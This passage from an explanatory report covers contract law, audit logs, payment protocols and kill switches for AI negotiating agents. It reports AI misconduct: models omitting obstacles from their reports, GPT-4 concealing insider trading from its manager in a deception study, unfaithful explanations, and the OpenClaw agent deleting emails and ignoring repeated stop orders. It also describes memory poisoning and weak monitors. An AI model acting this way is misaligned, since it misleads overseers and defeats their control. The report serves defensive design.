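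The majority counted anything that the person running the software learns before the contract forms, as well as what was known at the time of programming. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer sees on the dashboard that supplier C's bot is quoting $4.50 for a $45 part, and lets the agent accept. The manufacturer could lose the contract because its buyer knew about the error and took advantage of it. Watching an agent closely therefore creates a legal risk as well as a benefit.

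Article 8 might have helped Quoine's customers, because its test includes what B2C2 ought to have known. But it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have cited the exchange's rule that filled orders were final.

### Agreeing beforehand what counts as unexpected

Two firms that trade regularly can settle these questions themselves. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft wording in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They are preparing it for the European Law Institute (ELI), an organisation of lawyers that drafts model rules, together with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft, which is dated 28 May 2026. Firms could put the terms in a framework contract, and a marketplace could put them in its rules.

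The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the $55 deal comes out differently under each.

The narrowest covers actions outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the agent. If the manufacturer's framework contract with A allows orders at up to $60 a unit, a deal at $55 is not unexpected. The manufacturer could write $50 into the contract instead, but then A would know its limit. A loose ceiling is the sensible choice here, and it would still catch an order at $550 a unit.

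Another definition covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the system's nature and purpose. This resembles the first condition in Article 8, and A would again argue that a price just below its opening offer was ordinary.

Under the remaining definition, a deal is unexpected if it departs from the settings that the user gave the agent. The manufacturer set a limit of $50, so $55 looks unexpected. This definition protects the manufacturer best and A worst, because A can't see the setting and has only the manufacturer's word for it. A buyer that regrets a deal would be tempted to claim a limit that it never set. A should therefore insist on a record of the settings that the manufacturer can't alter afterwards. The definition also requires the user to have chosen its settings "in accordance with this contract", and it is arguable whether a private limit of $50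 meets that test when the contract allows $60.

The definition only determines whether the deal was unexpected. The consequences then depend on which of four alternative clauses applies. The table assumes the $55 deal has met the relevant test.

| Clause in the draft | What the manufacturer must do | What happens to the $55 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Nothing | It does not bind the manufacturer |
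| Option B | Object promptly and ask for a joint review | It stands unless supplier A agrees to release the manufacturer |
| Option C | Promptly reject or accept the deal | The manufacturer chooses; the clause does not settle what silence means |
| Option D | Reject the deal promptly | It falls if the notice is prompt and stands if not |

Option A is hard on the supplier, which might order materials for a contract that does not exist. Option B gives the manufacturer little more than the right to ask. Option C lets the manufacturer keep the deal if prices rise and drop it if they fall, at least until the time allowed by "promptly" runs out. Option D has some of the same weakness, but it is the most workable of the four because continued silence can count as a yes. The parties should replace "promptly" with a number of hours. If the agent accepts at 16:50 on Friday and the buyer first sees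 the deal at 09:00 on Monday, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether a notice at 09:15 is prompt.

The parties can also include a clause listing the systems they may use. Under one version, a firm that uses an unlisted system bears the consequences of whatever the system does and must compensate the other side for losses. The firm may also lose the right to claim that any outcome was unexpected. A purchasing department that replaces its agent would need to update the list before the new agent sends a message.

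The European Law Institute's project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* is due to run until March 2027 and will also cover consumer contracts. A European Commission expert group, due to start in July 2026, will help the Commission write model terms for contracts made with AI. Until such terms are common, most suppliers and buyers will have to rely on general contract law.

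### Consumers

A consumer is less able than a firm to test an agent or negotiate a framework contract. In May 2025, the European Law Institute published separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained that Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect of it (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025).

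As Sørensen described it, Article 22 goes further than UNCITRAL's rule. Under UNCITRAL's rule, an unexpected action is attributed to the user, but in countries that adopt Article 8, the other side sometimes can't rely on it. Article 22 restricts attribution itself, and her account doesn't mention what the trader knew. Someone who asks an assistant for one printer and gets ten would have a good case, even if the shop saw nothing odd about the order.

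The shop then bears the cost of somebody else's faulty software. At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this is fair to traders, and the European Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer warned that some of the rules might be too rigid and hold back innovation. The case for protecting the consumer is stronger when the shop can easily ask "Did you mean ten?" than when it has already made something to order. There is much less reason to shift the loss between businesses such as the manufacturer and A, which both chose to use agents and can insure themselves.

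### What the supplier believes about the agent's authority

The manufacturer could also argue that the agent had no authority to pay $55. With human agents, lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the principal has led the other side to believe it permitted. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to customer-service chatbots: the bot's scripts and protocols set its actual authority, while its apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to think.

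The Principles of International Commercial Contracts are rules that firms can choose for their contracts. Under Article 2.2.5, which UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces, an agent that exceeds its authority does not normally bind the principal. But if the principal led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, it can't deny that authority. If the purchasing department told A that "our agent is handling this order" without mentioning the $50 limit or the approval step, A could reasonably believe that an acceptance at $55 was final.

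The manufacturer can narrow the agent's apparent authority by telling all three suppliers at the start that no order binds the company until a named buyer signs it. This doesn't reveal the price limit or the deadline. But suppliers may hold back their best price from an agent that can't commit.

Agency law does not fit software perfectly, because a program can't be a party to anything. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* considers whether to apply it anyway, and notes that a Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as a tool, "an interactive component" of the airline's website. UNCITRAL's guide does not change agency law. Agency law applies directly when one company runs the software on behalf of another, as Pactum partly does for its clients. If a firm runs its own agent, a court could reach much the same result through Article 7 or by comparing the software to an employee.

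Ending the agent's authority raises the same difficulty. Under Article 2.2.10 of the Principles published by the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT (2016), the end of an agent's authority doesn't affect a third party that neither knew nor ought to have known of it. If the manufacturer revokes its agent's authority in an internal memo at 14:00, but a copy of the program is still running and accepts an offer from B at 14:05, B can probably hold the manufacturer to the deal. A firm that stops an agent therefore needs to cut off its credentials, to prevent further messages, and tell the other party, so that it can't rely on any that get through.

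The same article lets an agent whose authority has ended do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. A human agent might use this to cancel a duplicate order. A firm that has just stopped a program for misbehaving would be unwise to leave that judgement to the program.

### Friday at 14:00

Suppose the price check works and the week goes as planned. The agent sends A a firm offer at $48 with the buyer's approval, and A accepts. B then makes its own offer at $47. C is still negotiating.

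| Supplier | Position at 14:00 | What the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has accepted 1,000 units at $48 | $48,000 |
| B | Offers 1,000 units at $47 until 18:00 | Nothing, unless it accepts |
| C | Is discussing price and delivery | Nothing, unless a message amounts to an acceptance |

If the purchasing department stops the agent now, the contract with A still binds it. The department can only perform the contract, renegotiate it or pay for breaking it. A human can still accept B's offer. The department should read the messages with C before assuming that there is no contract. "We'll take 1,000 at your price, please send the paperwork" may be an acceptance, whatever the intention behind it.

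The risk is greatest between 17:00 and 18:00, because the agent's mandate ends at 17:00 and B doesn't know that. If the agent is still running at 17:30 and accepts B's offer, it has no actual authority, but B has no reason to doubt it, so the manufacturer could owe $95,000 for 2,000 units. The manufacturer could tell B when the agent's authority ends, but that might invite B to stall. Until the order is safe, the manufacturer does better to rely on controls that stop the agent from sending anything after 17:00.

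### Taking back an offer

Legal systems differ on whether B can revoke its offer before 18:00. UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods* (1980) governs the question for many international sales of goods. Under Article 16, a party may revoke an offer if the revocation reaches the other side before that side has sent its acceptance. But the party can't revoke if the offer indicates, by a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise, that it is irrevocable, or if the other side has reasonably relied on the offer staying open.

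Article 16 was a compromise, and lawyers still disagree about how to read it. In German law, an offer generally binds the party that made it for the period stated. In English law, a stated time usually means only that the offer lapses then, and B could withdraw earlier unless the manufacturer had paid to keep it open. In the United States, a merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open for a stated time is binding without payment for up to three months. When an offer under the convention says only "valid until 18:00", lawyers may therefore disagree, depending on their training, about whether this is a promise to keep the offer open until then or just an expiry time.

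An agent should avoid the ambiguity by writing either "irrevocable until 18:00" or "expires at 18:00 and may be withdrawn earlier". The manufacturer would want B's offers to be irrevocable and its own to be withdrawable. If the manufacturer can't revoke its offer to a supplier, its budget ledger has to keep the money reserved until the offer expires, even after the agent has sent a withdrawal.

### Paying to leave a contract

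The parties can also agree in advance on a fee that each side would owe for leaving the deal. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed this for automated negotiation in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. Either party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its fee to the other. The higher the fee, the more binding the contract, so the parties can choose any level of commitment from almost none to nearly binding.

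Suppose the $48,000 contract with A has a $2,000 exit fee, and at 15:00 C offers the same parts for $43,000. Switching to C would save $5,000 on the parts, or $3,000 after the fee. The manufacturer should switch for any equivalent offer below $46,000.

Sandholm and Lesser were responding to problems with the usual way to allow for surprises, a contract that lists future events and what happens in each case. A firm can't foresee every event, the list grows rapidly when events interact, and a party that alone can observe an event may lie about it. An exit fee requires no list because each side decides for itself whether its circumstances have changed enough to make leaving worthwhile.

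Exit fees can also make a deal possible when the two sides couldn't agree on a binding contract. Suppose a supplier must fill its order book tonight and won't sell below $47,000. The buyer has a 50% chance of finding the goods tomorrow for $43,000 and will otherwise pay $50,000. Waiting costs the buyer $46,500 on average, so no binding price suits both. Now suppose they agree on $47,500 with a $2,000 exit fee for the buyer. If the buyer finds the cheaper goods, it leaves and pays $45,000 in all. Otherwise it stays and pays $47,500. Its average cost is $46,250, which is less than the cost of waiting. The supplier also gains, because it earns either $500 above its minimum or the $2,000 fee, provided it has spent nothing on the order before the buyer leaves.

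Each party may wait for the other to leave first. Suppose A also has a $2,000 exit fee and must decide after the manufacturer, and C's $43,000 offer will remain open. If the manufacturer leaves now, it gains $3,000. If it waits, it gains $7,000 if A leaves (the $5,000 saving plus A's fee) and nothing if A stays. Waiting is better when the chance that A will leave exceeds 3,000/7,000, or about 43%. If C offers $45,500 instead, the threshold falls to 500/4,500, or about 11%. As a result, some contracts will survive even though both parties would be better off without them. Sandholm and Lesser proved that exit fees can still raise both parties' expected gains, even with this strategic waiting, in a model where the two parties care only about average gains and their outside offers are unrelated.

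The serious objection to a low exit fee is that it makes a contract less reliable. A might buy steel and turn away another customer because of the order. If the manufacturer then cancels, which costs A $6,000, and pays a $2,000 fee, A loses $4,000 while the manufacturer gains $3,000. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that an exit can cost the other side more than it earns the party that leaves. A supplier that expects this will charge more than $48 a unit, or wait to start work until it is sure of the order. The fee can rise over time to reflect A's costs, perhaps from $500 on the first day to $6,000 once production begins. A may also receive a better offer, so a manufacturer that needs its parts on time should want A to face a high exit fee too.

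The agent also has to change suppliers in the right order. If C withdraws after the manufacturer has left A, the factory has no parts and the firm has lost $2,000. The agent should first get an offer from C that C can't revoke for an hour, then leave A, then accept C's offer.

Exit fees would also let the agent bargain with several suppliers at once. Sandholm and Lesser suggest making the same low-commitment offer to several parties and backing out of all but one of the deals they accept. Three offers of $46,000, each with a $2,000 exit fee, would cost at most $46,000 plus two fees, or $50,000, which is the manufacturer's budget. Without the right to back out, the manufacturer could owe $138,000.

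The lower figure assumes that someone exits the two surplus contracts in time. If an operator stops the agent after all three suppliers have accepted, and nobody else knows about the exit rights, the manufacturer still owes $138,000. Whoever takes over must be able to see immediately what the agent has agreed to, with whom, and the deadline for exiting each contract.

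## Audit logs: what to record and how to make it trustworthy

Whoever takes over from a stopped agent needs a record of its open offers and finished deals. A supplier that disputes a deal also needs the record, as does a manager who wants to know why the agent paid $48. The manager may suspect that the agent left something out, and the supplier may suspect that the manufacturer changed the record afterwards.

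### Transcripts, traces, receipts and audit logs

Firms keep several kinds of record about an agent, and people often call all of them logs.

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The messages between the agent and supplier A | The $50 limit, the buyer's approval and the talks with B and C |
| Debugging trace | The program's internal steps, such as model calls, errors and timings | Often, who authorised the action |
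| Receipt | One party's confirmation of a single event, such as A's acceptance | Everything that led up to the event |
| Audit log | What the agent did, on what information and under whose authority | Anything that nobody thought to record |

Audit logs and debugging traces serve different purposes, although a trace's detail makes the two easy to confuse. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents that trade securities, points out that tracing tools serve the engineers who run an agent, while an auditor has to judge the agent independently. Traces have limits even for engineers. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

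Ren and colleagues propose a test for an adequate log. A reviewer should be able to use the records alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the tools the agent used, the result and any human intervention.

### A record of one round

On Friday morning, the manufacturer's agent asks the buyer to approve a firm offer to A at $48. The record of that round might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
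|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 10:52:07 |
| Mandate | Version 1, from Monday: 1,000 units at up to $50 each, $50,000 in total, by Friday 17:00 |
| Inputs | A's message of 10:14 asking for $49; B's latest price of $49.50; C's refusal of $45 |
| Tool calls | Purchase history: the last order cost $51 a unit. Request for C's current price: timed out |
| Model | Name and version of the model, version of its instructions, settings |
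| Offer | 1,000 units from A at $48, expiring on Friday at 13:00 |
| Limit check | Passed; $48,000 reserved, $2,000 free |
| Approval | The buyer, at 10:49, after three minutes |
| Agent's stated reason | "A's price is the best available" |
| Outcome | In a later record: A accepted at 11:31 |

The outcome needs its own record because A takes 39 minutes to reply, and nobody should add to a finished record. The later record refers back to the offer.

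The log must identify the version of the mandate because limits change. If the buyer raises the price limit to $51 on Wednesday and lowers it again on Thursday, a reviewer can't judge a $50.50 deal without knowing which version applied when the agent agreed to it.

The model's version matters for a similar reason. Companies that host models can update them without notice, so a firm may not be running the model it tested. Rerunning the agent later does not reliably show what it did. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which Ren and colleagues survey, Khatchadourian reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs, but were only 20% to 42% accurate. The manufacturer's log has to contain the actual $48 offer because a rerun might produce $47.

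If an agent has a memory, its log also needs a field for what it recalled. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trade. On day 1, an agent reads a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 triggers a review. The reviewer can trace both purchases to the headline only if the log shows when the agent stored the belief and which orders relied on it. A supplier could do similar damage by telling the manufacturer's agent that B's factory is about to close. The agent might then avoid B for months, even after people have forgotten the message.

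In the same example, the agent's records show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. No one could have found the difference from the agent's own log, however detailed it was. The manufacturer can likewise check its log against A's order confirmation.

Structured messages make a log easier to check. In the protocol that Albayaydh and Zhao tested, every message has a type, such as offer, counter-offer, accept or reject, so a program can find all the acceptances by their label. The software that read the free-text dialogues made errors, so their first count made unstructured negotiations look much less successful than they were. An audit narrowed the gap. A firm whose software misreads a message to C in the same way could overlook a contract.

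Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five elements of a complete log: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded more than three. The studies most often recorded reasoning and inputs, and rarely recorded human intervention. Many were benchmarks or simulations that didn't need an audit log, and Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional. Commercial systems may therefore keep better logs, but published research gives buyers little reason to assume so.

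### The agent's account of itself

The agent's stated reason for choosing A was that A had the best price available. The agent lacked the information to support this claim, because its request for C's current price timed out. If the approval request repeated the claim without mentioning the failure, the buyer approved the offer on a false basis.

Recent models do leave out such things. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Some may remain, so the software that carries out the tool calls should record each call itself. The failed request to C then appears in the log whether or not the agent mentions it.

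Ren and colleagues' general rule is that an agent's reasoning is "a claim to test, not a record". They describe *Strategic Deception*, an experiment in which researchers put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of trades, pressured it and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on that information, and its reports to its manager usually concealed this. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers designed the scenario to tempt it, but explanations can also be wrong without temptation. When AlMarri and colleagues (2025) asked models which inputs had mattered in ordinary financial classification tasks, the answers did not match what had driven the results.

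The log should still include the explanation, because a reviewer can use it to decide what to look up. If the agent states that B can't deliver before the 20th, the reviewer can check B's messages in a minute. A match shows that the stated fact is true, but not that the agent chose A because of it.

Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would. The agent's own account ranks lowest, followed by internal records such as order logs, then reruns and inspection of the model, and finally confirmation from an exchange, broker or other outside source. Private negotiations have no exchange, so the best outside record is usually the counterparty's. The counterparty has its own interests, so its record is most convincing where it agrees with the manufacturer's.

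A log that the agent can rewrite is no more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did, however detailed the log is. Separate software should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

### Linking the records with a hash chain

Keeping the agent away from the log doesn't stop the manufacturer's staff from editing it. A hash chain makes many such edits detectable.

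A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256-bit hashes. The same data always gives the same hash. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

The logging software calculates a hash for each new record from that record and the previous hash:

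h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Suppose the log has four records: the mandate with its $50 limit, the buyer's approval, the firm offer to A and A's acceptance. If someone later changes the limit in record 1 to $54, h(1) changes. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so h(2), h(3) and h(4) change too. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it doesn't match the stored hashes.

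The chain misses other kinds of tampering, though:

| What happens | Does the chain alone reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits record 1 and leaves the stored hashes alone | Yes |
| Someone deletes record 2, the buyer's approval | Yes, because record 3 no longer fits |
| The software records an offer of $46 when the agent sent $48 | No, the chain preserves the false entry |
| The agent makes an offer by email and nothing records it | No |
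| Someone deletes record 4, the last one | No, the first three still form a valid chain |
| The operator rewrites the log and recalculates every hash | No, if it holds the only copy |

An operator could change the limit in record 1 and rebuild an entire chain of 100,000 records almost at once, because an ordinary laptop can calculate more than a million short hashes a second.

Numbering the messages to each supplier helps reveal missing log entries. If supplier A received messages 6, 7 and 8 but the manufacturer's log contains only 6 and 8, a reviewer will notice that 7 is missing. An email that bypasses the system has no number, so the reviewer can find it only by asking supplier A for its records.

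### Signatures and an outside copy

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If A signs its acceptance, the manufacturer can't forge it and A can't easily deny it, unless someone has stolen A's private key.

The manufacturer can also sign its own log, but it could just as easily sign a rewritten version. A rewrite is detectable if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the manufacturer sends h(3) to A along with the $48 offer, and A signs a receipt for it. If anyone at the manufacturer later changes or deletes any of the first three records, the log will no longer produce that hash.

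This protects only the records that existed when A received the hash. The manufacturer could still delete A's acceptance from its own log, although A would have a copy. It could also delete later records about B that A knows nothing about. Sending a hash to an independent auditor every few minutes would leave fewer records unprotected.

A hash doesn't reveal the records behind it unless someone can guess them. If the manufacturer shared h(1), and A knew everything in record 1 except the price limit, A could hash the record with each of the 2,001 possible prices from $40.00 to $60.00. The price that produced a matching hash would be the limit. The logging software can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record.

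A salted hash would also help with the dispute over the $55 deal, in which A had only the manufacturer's word for the $50 limit. If the manufacturer had sent A a hash of its settings on Monday, it could now reveal the settings and the salt, and A could check that the limit was recorded before the deal. The hash would not prove that the limit was genuine. A buyer could record a $46 limit that it never enforces, then use it as an excuse to get out of any deal it regrets. An auditor could detect this by finding other deals above $46 that the buyer had kept without objecting.

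The manufacturer might also keep one log to show A and another to show B. An auditor can rule this out by collecting the hashes that all three suppliers received and checking that they come from the same chain.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signatures and hashes to purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The association's payments group will draw on AP2 and a framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

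In AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a mandate is a signed digital authorisation. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, such as the user's digital wallet provider and the merchant's payment processor.

If the user is present, they approve the final basket and payment directly. Otherwise, they approve in advance "open" mandates, which set conditions such as acceptable items, allowed merchants and a maximum amount. The user must see these conditions on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then finds a suitable basket and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary software to check the closed mandates against the user's conditions.

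| Document | Who signs it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | The merchant | What the merchant offered and at what price |
| Open mandates | The user, or the company that provides the agent | What conditions the user approved |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | Which basket and payment the agent chose |
| Checkout Receipt | The merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the authorisation to buy |
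| Payment Receipt | The merchant's payment processor | Whether the processor accepted the authorisation to pay |

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the signed basket, which ties the payment to the purchase. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates that hash, checks the signatures and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents are good evidence of what the user and each company saw.

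The evidence is weaker when the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, because the signature then proves only that the provider says the user approved. A user who denies seeing the approval screen would be disputing the provider's word.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so the design treats every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent may still choose a bad product, but the checks should keep it within the signed conditions. The agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. That rule would stop the manufacturer's agent from buying from both A and B under one authorisation. It is enforced mainly by conventional code on the agent's side, because the payment companies are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates.

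Separating the two mandates is useful in bargaining. If the manufacturer bought its parts through AP2, the $50,000 maximum would be in the Payment Mandate, which A does not normally receive. But the protocol lets one company play several roles, so if A processes its own payments, it could see the maximum after the sale and remember it for the next one.

AP2 provides evidence about a completed purchase but little about the bargaining before it. Version 0.1 listed real-time negotiation between buying and selling agents only as a long-term goal. The signed documents could prove that A sold 1,000 units at $48, but not that the agent opened at $44 or told C "We'll take 1,000 at your price" in a chat message. The manufacturer still needs its own log of the negotiation.

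### A complete record and an unpaid bill

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives an example of accurate records that still leave a dispute open. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. Nothing connects the charge to the task the user set.

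This can happen because the user may have given the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The retailer sees valid access and completes the sale, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel wants every company involved to record the same task reference and check the task's limits before acting. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) notes that AP2 meets some of these requirements. A retailer that required a Checkout Mandate would have refused the shirt order if the user had never signed one.

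AP2 would help less if the agent misunderstood the task and drafted a mandate that allowed the purchase. A user who approved it without reading carefully would then have signed evidence against themselves. Luitel proposes keeping the original request next to the structured limits so an investigator can compare the two. AP2 once had something similar, since the Intent Mandate in version 0.1 could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language.

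Even conclusive evidence that an agent disobeyed its instructions may not get the money back. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US rules on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts presume a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to make payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The shirt buyer could prove exactly what went wrong and still have to pay. For credit cards, the test is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin says this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions.

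The AP2 specification leaves dispute resolution to others, along with rules for how long to keep evidence and how to retrieve it. Its stated aim is to give payment networks evidence on which they can base liability rules. This is useful because the evidence can show whether the merchant skipped a check or the agent's provider misstated the user's wishes. A network could then make the company at fault pay, but someone would still have to write the rule requiring it.

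The card industry has started to address part of the problem. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised. A US Senate bill of July 2026 would require certain agents to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require evidence connecting the different companies' systems.

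### Secrets in the log

A log good enough to settle a dispute with A would also help A win the next negotiation, because it contains the $50 limit, the Friday deadline and the price of the last order. It also contains offers from B and C, which they may have made in confidence.

Logs also contain personal data. An agent that sells second-hand goods may record home addresses and why people need money. In a company, the log shows how long each buyer spent on each approval. This helps identify buyers who approve requests without reading them, but it is also a form of employee monitoring, and employees should know about it.

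The simplest protection is to give each reader only what they need:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Supplier A | Its own messages, its receipts and the hashes it received |
| The buyer | Prices, open offers and approvals for the buyer's own orders |
| Whoever takes over from the agent | All open offers and accepted deals, with expiry and exit deadlines |
| The auditor | Everything, without permission to change it |
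| The agent | Only the entries it needs for bargaining |

Hiding the real price limit from the agent is pointless if the agent can look it up in the log. The person who takes over from the agent needs access to the log in advance, because there is no time to request it at 16:50 on Friday.

Access rules are harder to trust when one company serves both the buyer and the seller, as Alibaba does on Xianyu. A seller there has no obvious way to check who at Alibaba can see the lowest price the seller would accept.

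Redaction is the removal of sensitive details before someone else sees a record. If the manufacturer redacts the price limit, the record no longer produces the right hash for the hash chain. Hashing each field separately, with its own salt, and building the chain from those hashes solves this problem. The manufacturer can then show A the time, the offer and the approval, and supply only the hash of the price limit. It can also erase some personal data later without breaking the chain.

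AP2 uses the same technique, which it calls selective disclosure. A user who allows purchases from three shops can prove to each shop that it is on the list without revealing the other two. The documentation also suggests adding decoy hashes so a shop can't count the hidden entries.

Redaction lets a party disclose only the facts that suit it. The manufacturer could show A the buyer's approval and hide that the approval took four seconds. An arbitrator should therefore be able to see fields that the other side can't.

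### Getting someone to read it

A log that nobody reads until after a loss can help explain the loss, but it won't prevent it. Firms can rarely read everything. If a firm runs 10,000 negotiations of ten rounds each, reading each round for one minute would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Random sampling catches common faults cheaply. If a fraction p of deals has a fault that a reviewer would recognise, the chance that a sample of n deals contains at least one of them is roughly

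1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of deals are bad, a sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time. But Liang and Xu found loss-making contracts between top models at a rate of only 3 in 1,440, and at that rate a sample of 60 would include one about 12% of the time. The firm should therefore review every large deal, every deal with a new supplier and every deal close to the limit, and sample the rest.

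The sample should include deals that went well. Ren and colleagues describe *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), in which Na, Wang and colleagues attacked teams of trading agents. The median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only losses would have missed many compromised decisions.

Automated alerts can catch some problems while there is still time to act, such as an acceptance without an approval, a second acceptance for the same order, or a log that stops recording entries while suppliers keep replying. Each alert needs to reach a named person who can stop the agent. Alert rules should be few and specific, because people will start to ignore alerts if there are too many, just as they stop reading approval requests.

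A language model could read far more of the log than a person could. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that has read-only access to the records and runs on a different model family from the agent it reviews. Conventional software would keep the records, rerun decisions and compare the reviewed agent's books with outside sources. The audit agent would draft findings and cite the record behind each one, and a human would check those records before signing off.

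Nobody has yet tested this design, and there is reason for caution. In *ReguSim* (2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues found that language models monitoring simulated traders relied on names that gave away each trader's role. Without those names, the monitors' scores on a standard measure of detection fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained classifier did better. A firm that wants to use a model as an auditor should first plant known faults in an old log and count how many the model finds.

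On Friday, the manufacturer would need only one simple alert, triggered when the agent keeps bargaining after an order is filled. A's acceptance filled the order at 11:31, but at 13:55 the agent is still discussing price and delivery with C. The alert would notify the buyer, who would then have to decide within minutes whether to stop the agent.

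## Kill switches: stopping an agent that is still negotiating

When the alert arrives at 13:55, the buyer can't tell whether the agent's talks with C are harmless or the start of a duplicate order. But the order is already filled, so the manufacturer loses nothing by stopping the agent. At 14:00 the buyer stops it with the kill switch, a control outside the agent.

The buyer needs to reach a safe state, in which no new commitments arise and a named person handles the existing ones. The kill switch may achieve all or only part of this, depending on what it is connected to.

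### Five ways to stop an agent

People use "stop" to mean at least five different acts. The table shows what each would do to the manufacturer's agent at 14:00, and none of them would cancel the contract with A.

| Act | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The agent keeps its memory and credentials but does nothing until someone resumes it | Someone resumes it too early, or an offer expires in the meantime |
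| Leaving one negotiation | The agent breaks off talks with C | The agent accepts B's offer |
| Revoking credentials | The agent loses the logins, keys and payment details it uses to act for the manufacturer | The operator overlooks one of them |
| Ending the process | The computer shuts the running program down | The program restarts, or a copy carries on |
| Stopping every copy | All running versions shut down, including backups | Someone starts a new one with credentials that still work |

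Ending the agent's process, which is what most people imagine a kill switch does, achieves little on its own. B receives no message that the agent has stopped, so B's offer of 1,000 units at $47 stays open until 18:00. Many firms also run software that restarts any program that stops, because a sudden halt is usually a fault. That software could restart the agent within seconds, with all its credentials. If the agent then reloads a memory saved before 11:31, it will have no record of A's acceptance and might accept B's offer too. The budget ledger should block the second purchase, but a fault in the ledger may be why the agent was stopped.

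Revoking credentials works against both restarted agents and copies, because a program without credentials can't send a supplier anything that looks official. It works only if the operator knows which credentials exist. A firm may run one copy of the agent for each supplier, a backup, and an old version that somebody was testing. Each may have its own login, so the operator needs a list of logins before an emergency.

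Pausing is the easiest act to reverse, which makes it the best response to a weak suspicion.

### A switch the agent can't ignore

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check her email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 18:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, where she shut the program down, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

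Yue said her inbox was too big for the agent to hold in its working memory, so the agent condensed the conversation and lost her original instruction. This explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after three orders to stop.

Her orders went through the same chat as every other message. They could work only if the program read them promptly and the model acted on them. Models have also disobeyed instructions in tests, as Umoh notes in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, so an operator should not rely on a stop that needs the agent's cooperation. Sending an instruction to stop is still worthwhile because it is easy and often works, but the operator also needs a separate control.

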